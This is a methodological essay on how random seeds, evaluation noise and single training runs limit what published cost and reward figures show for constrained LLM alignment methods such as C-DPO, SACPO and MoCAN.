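# Seed variance and the reporting of results in constrained language model alignment

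## What is a constrained alignment experiment, and what can change between two runs of it?

Constrained alignment trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm at or below a fixed limit. Alignment is the stage of training that fits a model's behaviour to human preferences after the model has learned to write. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, because answering every question in full will sometimes help people do damage, while refusing every risky question leaves the model of little use. Constrained alignment therefore gives each response two scores, a reward for how helpful it is and a cost for how harmful it is, and applies the limit to the expected cost.

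Constrained alignment training involves random choices at many points. A researcher who repeats a run with a different random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, gets a different model, and that model may exceed a limit that the first one stayed within.

### The constrained problem

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the split between reward and cost to language models. They asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. On these labels they trained a reward model and a cost model, networks that turn a prompt and a response into a single number. Both rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on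 the difference between their scores $s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training on cost differences alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, so the cost model also learns from the safety marks, which push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. This is why experiments often set the cost limit at 0.

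With the two scores in hand, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $C$ is the cost limit. The averages are over prompts $x$ and the model's responses $y$. The penalty term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the checkpoint where training starts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

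The constraint applies only to the average over responses. Dai and colleagues first wrote it for every response, then replaced it with an expectation because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all possible responses. A model can therefore meet the limit and still give harmful answers, if enough harmless ones offset them. Some papers instead require a safety score to stay above a threshold, including *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Flipping the sign of the score turns their versions into this one.

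The standard way to handle the constraint is to move it into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda C, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ, the dual variable, is the price of harm: it sets how much reward the training gives up to lower cost by one unit. At λ = 0 the training ignores cost altogether. For any fixed λ the best possible model has an exact formula:

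$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the net score $r - \lambda c$. Dividing by the normaliser $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Differences in net score affect the probabilities more when β is small, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

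Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the expected cost of this ideal model never rises as λ grows, so the right λ can be found with a one-dimensional search. The theory needs at least one model whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and a model that refuses anything doubtful usually meets this condition. Their result also means that whenever the right λ is above zero, the expected cost of the ideal model equals the limit exactly. The optimum therefore has no safety margin, and a real training run that produces a slightly more harmful model than the ideal one breaks the constraint.

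### Training for a given λ with DPO

The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ is of little direct use, because $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this for the case without a constraint, and it carries over. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$$

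The last term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

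Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model's weights, θ, without reinforcement learning. Each training step makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest corrections on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Training for a particular λ requires preference labels that reflect $r - \lambda c$, and the crowdworkers' labels do not. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) therefore relabels each pair by net score. Suppose (with invented numbers) that response A has reward 5 and cost 4, and response B has reward 2 and cost −3. At λ = 0.4 the net scores are 3.4 and 3.2, so A is preferred. At λ = 0.5 they are 3.0 and 3.5, so B is preferred. Huang and colleagues instead draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so at λ = 0.4 response A would win about 55% of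 the time.

Sampling the labels at random is closer to the theory than comparing the scores directly, which Liu and colleagues did to save computation. They prove that DPO recovers $\pi_\lambda$ if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the dataset is large enough to fit them perfectly. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so a trained model only approximates $\pi_\lambda$, and how closely it does so can differ from run to run.

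### One experiment from data to published number

Liu and colleagues' experiment with their method, C-DPO, illustrates the whole process. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on BeaverTails, a public dataset of paired responses with separate helpfulness and safety labels. This gave them the reference model. They drew 15,000 random pairs from BeaverTails and scored every response once with a published reward model and a published cost model.

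They then trained in rounds. In each round they relabelled the pairs for the current λ, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, and had the new model answer 1,000 prompts four times each. They used the average cost of those 4,000 responses to decide whether to raise or lower λ, which started at 0.5 and levelled off near 0.4. From all the rounds, they kept the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit of 0. For the final test they sampled 2,000 other prompts, generated five responses to each, and scored these with the same reward and cost models. The published averages for λ = 0.4 are a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58.

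A second team that repeated this experiment would probably get different figures. The table lists where chance enters, including two sources (sampled labels and a judge) that are present in Huang and colleagues' experiments but not in this one.

| Source of chance | What can differ | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training pairs | Which 15,000 pairs the model sees | Model |
| Reward and cost models | The labels and the seed behind them | Model; also the measurement if they score the test |
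| Preference labels | Which response wins, if labels are random draws | Model |
| Data order | The sequence of pairs in training | Model |
| Adapter initialisation and dropout | Starting values of the new weights; which inputs training skips | Model |
| Responses sampled to set λ | The estimated cost, hence λ and the choice of round | Model |
| Hardware | Rounding errors | Model and measurement |
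| Test prompts | Which questions the model answers | Measurement |
| Responses sampled in the test | What the model happens to write | Measurement |
| Judge | Which of two responses it prefers | Measurement |

### Chance that changes the model

The adapter in the table comes from LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This addition is the product of two narrow matrices. As *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains, the default is to fill one matrix with random numbers and the other with zeros. The product is then zero, so every run starts as the same model. The random matrix still influences the direction of the first updates, so two runs differ as soon as training begins.

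A training seed normally fixes the adapter's starting values, the dropout and the data order, but this depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, gives ± figures from three seeds that controlled only the starting values and dropout. A programming detail kept the data order identical in all three runs, so the paper treats its figures as a lower bound.

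The effect of leaving out one source of randomness is hard to predict because the sources' contributions do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Five models give only a rough estimate, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same pattern in 4,000 runs of an image classifier, with a spread of 0.158% when only initialisation varied and 0.160% when everything varied. Any small disturbance seems enough to send training to a different end point, and a second seems to add little. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), which studied image generators, varying a single source reproduced only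 51% to 77% of the full spread, so leaving one out would noticeably reduce the measured spread. None of these experiments used DPO to fine-tune models from a shared checkpoint, where the amounts may well be different.

Fixing every seed does not guarantee the same model. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds them, and that order can vary between runs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared repeated training runs with everything else held constant. The weights were identical after 10,000 steps on ordinary processors but diverged within 100 steps on GPUs.

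Results also vary for reasons that changing the seed does not cover. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, count the sampling of the data and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as β or the learning rate) among the sources that markedly affect results. Running five seeds on one dataset with one β does not measure the variation from either source.

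### Chance that changes only the measurement

Evaluation noise is the variation in the measured score of one finished model, and rounding contributes to it too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran fixed models in 12 hardware configurations. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word and should give the same text every time. For one model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the standard deviation was 1 to 2 points on the same contest and two other tests. Averages over many items can be steadier. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the same model produced different text on two GPUs in about 58% of calls in the main tests, yet no accuracy changed by more than 0.010.

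The judge that compares responses is a larger worry. Huang and colleagues had the language model gpt-4-turbo compare each trained model's responses with those of the starting model and counted the wins. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two small, older OpenAI models the same pairs of responses 50 times each, shuffling the order of the two responses. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made them hard to judge. Random flips largely cancel over thousands of prompts, but bias does not. In the same study, rewording the instruction changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two judges agreed with each other on only 76% of questions.

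The practical difference between the two kinds of chance is in what reduces them. The measured cost of run $i$ is roughly

$$\hat{c}_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

where μ is the average cost that the method produces over all possible runs, $u_i$ is the deviation of this particular model, and $e_i$ is evaluation noise. More prompts and more responses shrink $e_i$. They do nothing to $u_i$, which only further training runs can reveal.

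### Describing the spread

Suppose five training runs with different seeds give average test costs of −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8 and 0.2, against a limit of 0. The mean cost is −0.8. Four of the five models meet the limit, so the satisfaction rate is 80%.

The **standard deviation** describes how far individual runs lie from the mean. Squaring the five deviations, adding them up, dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives 0.60. This is the between-run standard deviation, slightly inflated by any evaluation noise in the five scores.

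The **standard error** describes the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it shrinks as more runs are added. Here it is 0.27.

A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated so that, if the whole five-run experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true average μ. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped variation, it extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the measured average, from −1.55 to −0.05. The whole interval is below the limit, although only four of the five models are.

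A **tolerance interval** is a range meant to contain a given share of individual runs. Here, the interval meant to contain 90% of all runs, with 95% confidence, extends 4.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from −3.4 to 1.8. It is this wide partly because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With unlimited runs and the same mean and standard deviation, it would narrow to between −1.8 and 0.2, while the confidence interval would shrink to a point.

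A paper could report these five runs as −0.8 ± 0.60, −0.8 ± 0.27 or −0.8 ± 0.75, depending on whether the ± stands for the standard deviation, the standard error or half the width of the confidence interval. A paper that reports only one trained model could also give the spread of cost across that model's responses, which contains no information about how much retraining would change the result.

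## How many training runs do published results rest on, and what do their ± figures measure?

The published results for C-DPO, SACPO and MoCAN, three constrained alignment methods from 2024, seem to rest on one training run per setting. All three papers give a ± or a confidence interval for some results, but none of these figures measures variation between training runs. C-DPO's ± measures how much one model's responses differ from each other, SACPO's measures how much a judge's repeated gradings differ, and MoCAN's intervals measure the variation from sampling test results.

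### The papers and their run counts

C-DPO is the method of Liu and colleagues, whose experiment was the worked example above. SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, trains a model for helpfulness and then uses the result as the reference model for training on harmlessness, or does the two in the opposite order. Each stage can use DPO or KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. MoCAN, the one-shot method that draws its preference labels at random, computes λ in advance from scored responses of the starting model and then trains once with DPO.

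Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) present a fourth, more recent method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, then use it in place of a reward model while training a second model on the harmlessness labels. This takes less memory than C-DPO and MoCAN because it needs two trained models instead of three.

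These four papers are a hand-picked group. All use DPO to pursue high reward under a limit on expected cost, all use models with about 7 billion parameters, and the later papers compare their methods with the earlier ones. The group leaves out methods that use reinforcement learning, such as Safe RLHF, and other variants of DPO, such as SafeDPO, which swaps the two responses in a preference pair when only the preferred one is unsafe. The table therefore cannot show what share of all constrained alignment papers repeat their training.

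| Method | Year | Starting model | Training runs per setting | What the ± or interval varies | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | 2024 | Llama-2-7B | Not stated; a single fixed seed implies one | Responses of one model | 2,000, with five responses each |
| SACPO | 2024 | Alpaca-7B | Not stated; one implied | Three GPT-4 gradings of the same responses | 129 for helpfulness, 83 for harmlessness |
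| MoCAN | 2024 | Alpaca-7B | Not stated; one implied | 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test results | Not stated; two responses for each prompt in the test set |
| Primal-dual DPO | 2025 | Alpaca-7B | No count in the main text | No ± in the main text | No count in the main text |

"One implied" marks an inference that the results rest on a single training run. The evidence is strongest for Liu and colleagues, who set every random seed to 42 throughout training and testing so that others could reproduce their results. Fixing the seed helps another team repeat the same run, but it doesn't show what a different seed would have produced. The SACPO and MoCAN papers list one model for each setting and describe no repeats.

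### What the printed uncertainties vary

Liu and colleagues report the cost of the C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 as −0.58 ± 16.70 but do not define the ±. They mention the "variances" of reward and cost over the responses, so 16.70 could be a variance or its square root, the standard deviation. Their description of the individual scores suggests the standard deviation. They write that the rewards of the model they started from divide almost evenly around zero, and they report its reward as 1.78 ± 7.07. If the rewards are roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation of 7.07 would put about 60% of responses above zero, and a variance of 7.07 would put about 75% there. They also write that most responses from Beaver-v1, the first model released by the Safe RLHF team, have costs below zero. Its reported cost of −11.64 ± 10.14 would put 87% of responses below zero if 10.14 is a standard deviation, and practically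 all of them if it is a variance.

On that reading, the ± helps estimate how many responses are unsafe. With a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, about 49% of the C-DPO model's responses would have a cost above 0, which the cost model treats as unsafe, even though the average meets the limit. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the costs are normally distributed. The ± describes the spread of one model's responses, so it doesn't indicate what the average cost would be if the model were retrained. Liu and colleagues interpret the large ± values similarly, attributing them partly to the diversity of the responses and partly to the training objective, which controls expected cost and puts little weight on its variance.

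Readers can check what a table's ± figures measure by looking for a model that the researchers downloaded instead of training. Its ± cannot come from repeated training, and the other columns of the same table normally use the same kind of ±. For example, Liu and colleagues downloaded the finished Beaver-v1 model and tested it, and their table gives it a ± of 10.14.

The label on SACPO's ± figures is misleading. Wachi and colleagues measure success by a win rate. GPT-4 scores a trained model's response and the starting model's response to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score wins. A table in the appendix headed "Significance Testing" gives the mean and standard deviation of each win rate "across three random seeds", which most readers of a machine-learning paper would take to mean three training runs. According to the accompanying text, GPT-4 evaluated each response three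 times. The same table gives a helpfulness win rate of 0.596 ± 0.013 for the released Safe RLHF model, which Wachi and colleagues did not train, so that ± cannot measure variation between their training runs.

Repeated grading measures only the judge's inconsistency, which is a small part of the evaluation noise. Each of the 83 harmlessness prompts accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of the win rate. All but one of the printed standard deviations for harmlessness are no larger than that, so the judge's inconsistency usually moved the result by no more than one prompt's worth. The prompts, the responses and the training run all stayed the same, and changing any of them could move the result further. Repeated grading also doesn't reveal a bias that GPT-4 shows every time it grades.

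The exception is a model trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, whose win rate is 0.696 ± 0.074. Three win rates with a standard deviation of 0.074 must span at least 13 percentage points. Either GPT-4 judged the same responses very differently from one evaluation to the next, or the figure is a misprint. Wachi and colleagues call the standard deviations "fairly small" and do not discuss this one.

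The SACPO paper concludes that the results support its main claims "in a statistically meaningful manner". Its appendix reports means and standard deviations but no hypothesis test. Those figures support the narrower claim that GPT-4 would probably give similar verdicts if asked again about the same responses, but they don't show whether SACPO would produce an equally good model if someone ran it again.

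MoCAN's 95% confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, a standard technique for estimating uncertainty from a single sample. A program usually draws as many results as the original sample contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the new sample and repeats the procedure, in MoCAN's case 1,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages. All 1,000 samples consist of test results from the same trained model, so the interval doesn't measure how results vary between training runs. Drawing more samples would only reduce the random error in calculating the interval.

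The MoCAN intervals are still the most informative of the three, because each can be compared with a prediction. For each of eight values of λ, the researchers predicted how much training would lower the average cost, then trained a model and measured the actual reduction. Six of the eight intervals contain the prediction, one of them only at its edge. The other two lie above it, meaning that those models turned out safer than predicted. At λ = 0.50, the predicted reduction was 1.20 and the interval runs from 1.24 to 1.91. At λ = 0.90, the prediction was 3.47 and the interval runs from 3.61 to 4.14.

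If the predictions were exact, the intervals covered every source of random variation, and the eight results were independent, two or more misses would occur about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a source of error that the intervals don't cover. It could be variation between training runs, the random draw of preference labels, or a systematic error in the prediction. With only one model at each λ, there is no way to distinguish these explanations.

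SACPO's ± and MoCAN's interval each capture part of the evaluation noise $e_i$, and C-DPO's ± describes the individual responses that are averaged to give $\hat{c}_i$. None of the three papers estimates the size of $u_i$, the deviation of a particular trained model.

A clear label, such as the account in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* of what its three seeds controlled, would prevent much of the confusion.

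### Results without a printed uncertainty

Du and colleagues report their main results as average reward and cost scores on two sets of test prompts, with no ± in the main text. They report that their models at λ = 2, 3 and 4 beat almost all the alternatives on the test portion of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preference labels. Beaver-v3, a later Safe RLHF model, did better, and P-SACPO, a version of SACPO that averages the weights of a helpful model and a cautious one, did about as well. They also describe a version of their method that adjusts λ during training as "significantly" better than P-SACPO, but because they give no uncertainty beside the averages, the word can only mean "a lot" here, not statistically significant.

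A large gap may well remain after retraining, and a missing ± does not make the average wrong. Results such as "comparable to P-SACPO" are harder to interpret. If each method's average comes from one trained model, readers can't tell whether the two methods are equal or the better one had an unlucky run.

Human evaluation also leaves open how much results vary between training runs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit. It reports that human evaluators preferred its model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Using human judges avoids some of the worries about GPT-4 as a judge, but the preference rate still only measures choices between the responses of finished models. If the 60% came from 1,000 independent comparisons, its standard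 error would be about 1.5 percentage points, or about 0.5 with 10,000. Neither figure would indicate how often people would prefer a model from a second training run.

### Many trained models, few repeats

A paper can report many training runs without repeating any of them. Wachi and colleagues list 19 models that they trained for their main experiment, three with one stage of training and 16 with two. The 16 come from four combinations of method and order, each at four settings of the safety stage. Another six models are averages of the weights of existing ones and needed no further training. There appears to be only one model for each of the 25 configurations.

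The 25 are also not independent of each other. The table lists a single DPO model trained for helpfulness, and eight of the two-stage models seem to start from it. The three P-SACPO models also combine it, in different proportions, with one of those eight. If that first model happened to come out unusually helpful, the advantage would carry over to much of the table. Agreement among the models built from it would then look like confirmation from many experiments, even though it came partly from one lucky training run.

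The primal-dual DPO models also depend on earlier training runs. Du and colleagues use a helpfulness model from the first stage to supply the reward information for the second, and they train their adjustable-λ version starting from the model they had already trained at λ = 2. An appendix experiment varies the first-stage model, which tests part of this dependence.

For C-DPO, Liu and colleagues ran 15 rounds of training to search for the best λ, so the rounds were not repeats of one setup. The eighth and ninth come close to a repeat because both used nearly the same λ, near its best value, but they also used the same seed and the same pairs of responses. Both rounds also belong to a single search, and a new search could have settled on a different λ.

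Training at several settings gives some indirect evidence about noise. Large random differences between runs are less likely if scores change smoothly as a setting changes, whereas erratic changes mean something is adding noise. At all four settings in SACPO, models that used KTO for the safety stage had lower harmlessness win rates than models that used DPO, which one unlucky run of that stage could not explain. Results are much harder to interpret when only one or two stand out.

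In theory, the order of the two stages should make no difference to Wachi and colleagues' results. In their experiments it often did, most noticeably at the setting with the odd ± of 0.074. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to represent the ideal solution, or that DPO may not have found it, but say they have no definitive explanation. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference. Training several times in each order would have shown whether the difference between orders was larger than the difference between runs of the same order.

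### Shared baselines and shared scorers

Comparisons between methods involve a second trained model, the baseline, and its luck matters as much as that of the new method. The gap in measured cost between a new method A and a baseline B is

$$\hat{c}_A - \hat{c}_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (u_A - u_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Only the first bracket is the real difference between the methods, but with one run of each, it can't be separated from the second. If both methods have a between-run standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their runs are independent, the second bracket has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With the standard deviation of 0.60 from the invented five-run example above, two equally good methods would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.85.

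The C-DPO, SACPO and MoCAN papers all use the first released Safe RLHF model as a baseline. This is reasonable, since it saves computing time and lets every team test the same model, but it means that all three papers rely on a single training run of Safe RLHF. If that run turned out worse than Safe RLHF usually does, every new method would look better by the same amount. If between-run variation is the same for all methods and evaluation noise is negligible, the errors in any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Three reported improvements on Safe RLHF are therefore weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be.

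The three released Safe RLHF models went through different numbers of rounds of data collection and fine-tuning, as Wachi and colleagues explain. They are therefore not repeats of the same training run, and a difference between version 1 and version 3 combines the effect of the extra rounds with chance variation.

Baselines can also differ from the new method in their starting model. Liu and colleagues trained C-DPO from their own fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, while Beaver-v1 started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. The reported gap between them combines the effects of the training method, the starting model and random variation in both runs. SACPO and MoCAN use the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF, which removes the difference in starting model.

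The practice continues with newer methods. Du and colleagues compare their models with existing open-source ones, including Beaver-v3, SACPO and P-SACPO. For MoCAN's sister method, which learns from preference labels without separate reward and cost models, they chose the version that had performed best in the original experiments. When each version is trained only once, the best score probably reflects some luck as well as a good setting, so a retrained copy would tend to do a little worse.

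The C-DPO, MoCAN and primal-dual DPO papers all report test scores from the same published reward and cost models, which Safe RLHF experiments had already used. Training those models also involved randomness, and none of the papers describes training a second pair to see whether the results would change. Any error in the shared cost model affects all three sets of results in the same direction, so averaging across the papers would not remove it.

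Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model makes such mistakes because the comparisons used to train it can outweigh the safety marks. For $k$ responses to one prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ safety marks, so five responses give ten comparisons and five marks. The comparisons can lead the model to rate a harmless response unsafe because another response was even more harmless. In one of their examples, a character in a story needs to pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model rated this response unsafe. The examples were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how common the problem is, but they identify an error that retraining the language model could not expose.

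### Guarantees that hold "with high probability"

Several of these papers prove that their method will come close to meeting the cost limit. The proofs involve probability, but they don't make up for the missing repeat training runs because they cover a different source of randomness.

The theoretical results of Wachi and colleagues rest on bounds on the error in the estimated reward and safety scores. These bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$, over the collection of the preference data. If the data were collected many times, the bounds would hold for at least that share of the datasets. The proof then assumes that the model is the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so it does not account for differences between runs on the same data caused by data order, adapter initialisation or rounding.

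Du and colleagues prove a similar bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit. The bound shrinks as the number of training rounds grows, as the preference data cover more of the possible responses, and as people check more responses for safety. The proof again assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round. The bound applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds, so the model from an individual round may do worse. The models in their experiments differ from those in the theorem. Four use a fixed λ, and a fifth adjusts λ using a published cost model instead of human checks.

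The "certifiable" part of Pandit and colleagues' method has the same limitation. They prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the violation of the limit as small as desired, provided training finds an optimal solution. In practice, they use a moderate penalty and do not calculate the size the theorem requires.

Such proofs are useful for showing that a method has the right target, but experiments are needed to measure how far real runs land from it. A direct test of the SACPO bound would also need several datasets, because its probability is about new data, which five seeds on one dataset would not test.

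### What repeats would have cost

Wachi and colleagues needed about one hour for each training stage on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so their 19 models took roughly 19 hours in total. Five complete repeats of one two-stage setting would have taken about ten hours. At this scale, computing time is therefore a less convincing reason to train each model only once than it is for the largest models, where it may be decisive.

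MoCAN was slower, at about 15 hours per model, but it ran on a single, cheaper GPU. Training at eight values of λ took around 120 hours, while five seeds at one value would have taken 75. The researchers trained at different values to show how helpfulness and safety trade off, which was a good reason. But with fewer values, they could have run several seeds at one of them in the same 120 hours and got a first estimate of the variation between runs.

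Conference rules did little to encourage repeated training. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, makes researchers fill in a checklist that asks whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Its guidelines ask them to state which sources of variation the error bars capture, and give initialisation and the train-test split as examples, but don't require them to train more than once. The SACPO team answered "yes" on the basis of the three GPT-4 gradings, and the MoCAN team did so on the basis of the bootstrap intervals.

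## Can one trained model show that a method meets the cost limit?

A large enough test of one trained model can show that the model meets the cost limit. It usually can't show that the training method does, because another run could produce a more harmful model. The exception is when the model's cost is so far below the limit that no plausible variation between runs would put another model over it.

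A company that wants to release one trained model needs to know only whether that model meets the cost limit, even if the training run was lucky. This means checking that $\mu + u_1 \le C$, where $\mu$ is the average over all runs and $u_1$ is the model's deviation from it. A researcher who proposes a new method is making a claim about models that other people will train. That claim could mean that $\mu$ meets the limit, or that most individual runs do, which is usually harder to show. Supporting either version requires some idea of how large the deviations $u_i$ are.

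### Three sources of uncertainty in a reported mean

Suppose a team trains $R$ models with different seeds, tests them all on the same $P$ prompts, and samples $K$ responses to each prompt from each model. The variance of the overall average cost, which is the square of its standard error, is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{R\,P\,K}$$

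$\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the between-run standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much average cost varies across prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{response}}$ measures how much cost varies across responses to the same prompt. The formula leaves out a term for prompts that one trained model handles well and another handles badly. That term shrinks as $R \times P$ grows. For a claim about a single finished model, the first term drops out.

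Sampling more responses to each prompt shrinks only the last term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with right-or-wrong answers and questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Making the model's answers less random doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Miller's examples, always taking the most likely answer removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions.

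Testing on more prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. With one trained model, $R = 1$, so all of $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ remains, and the test results contain no information about its size.

"Seed" can refer to the randomness in sampling a model's answers as well as in training it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and suggests measuring the noise directly by changing the seed and drawing new answers. That seed controls only what a finished model writes, so using ten such seeds still tests only one training run.

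### C-DPO's cost of −0.58

The C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 against a limit of 0, and the costs of individual responses had a standard deviation of about 16.70. Liu and colleagues scored 10,000 responses, five for each of 2,000 prompts. If all 10,000 were independent, the standard error would be 16.70/√10,000 = 0.167 and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.91 to −0.25, so the model would clearly meet the limit.

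However, five responses to the same prompt are probably not independent. A question about smuggling is likely to produce several high-cost responses, while one about cooking is likely to produce none. In the extreme case, all five responses to a prompt would have the same cost, and the test would contain only 2,000 independent results. The standard error would then be 16.70/√2,000 = 0.373, and the interval would run from −1.31 to 0.15, which includes values above the limit.

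The usual remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends whenever test items come in related groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall average. When scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these differences add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, about three times the ordinary 0.44.

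For C-DPO, each prompt is a cluster of five responses. It is simpler to average the five costs for each prompt and compute an ordinary standard error from the 2,000 averages, which gives almost the same result. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent.

The result depends on ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of the mean is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be if the responses were independent. Liu and colleagues do not report ρ, but it could be calculated from their individual scores. The interval for this model includes 0 if ρ exceeds about 0.53. In Miller's example with evenly spread questions, ρ is one third.

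The table adds a between-run standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody has published this value for C-DPO, so 0.5 is an assumption chosen only to show the effect.

| Responses to the same prompt | 95% interval for this model's cost | 95% interval for the method's average cost, assuming a between-run standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.91 to −0.25 | −1.61 to 0.45 |
| One third of variance from prompts | −1.08 to −0.08 | −1.68 to 0.52 |
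| Identical in cost | −1.31 to 0.15 | −1.80 to 0.64 |

Every interval in the last column includes 0. Even with unlimited prompts and responses, the interval for the method would run from −1.56 to 0.40.

A between-run standard deviation of 0.5 accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in individual costs, since the standard deviation between responses is 16.70. But all 10,000 responses come from the same training run, so they form a single cluster, and averaging them doesn't reduce the deviation they share. If the responses are otherwise independent, this deviation more than triples the standard error, from 0.167 to 0.527.

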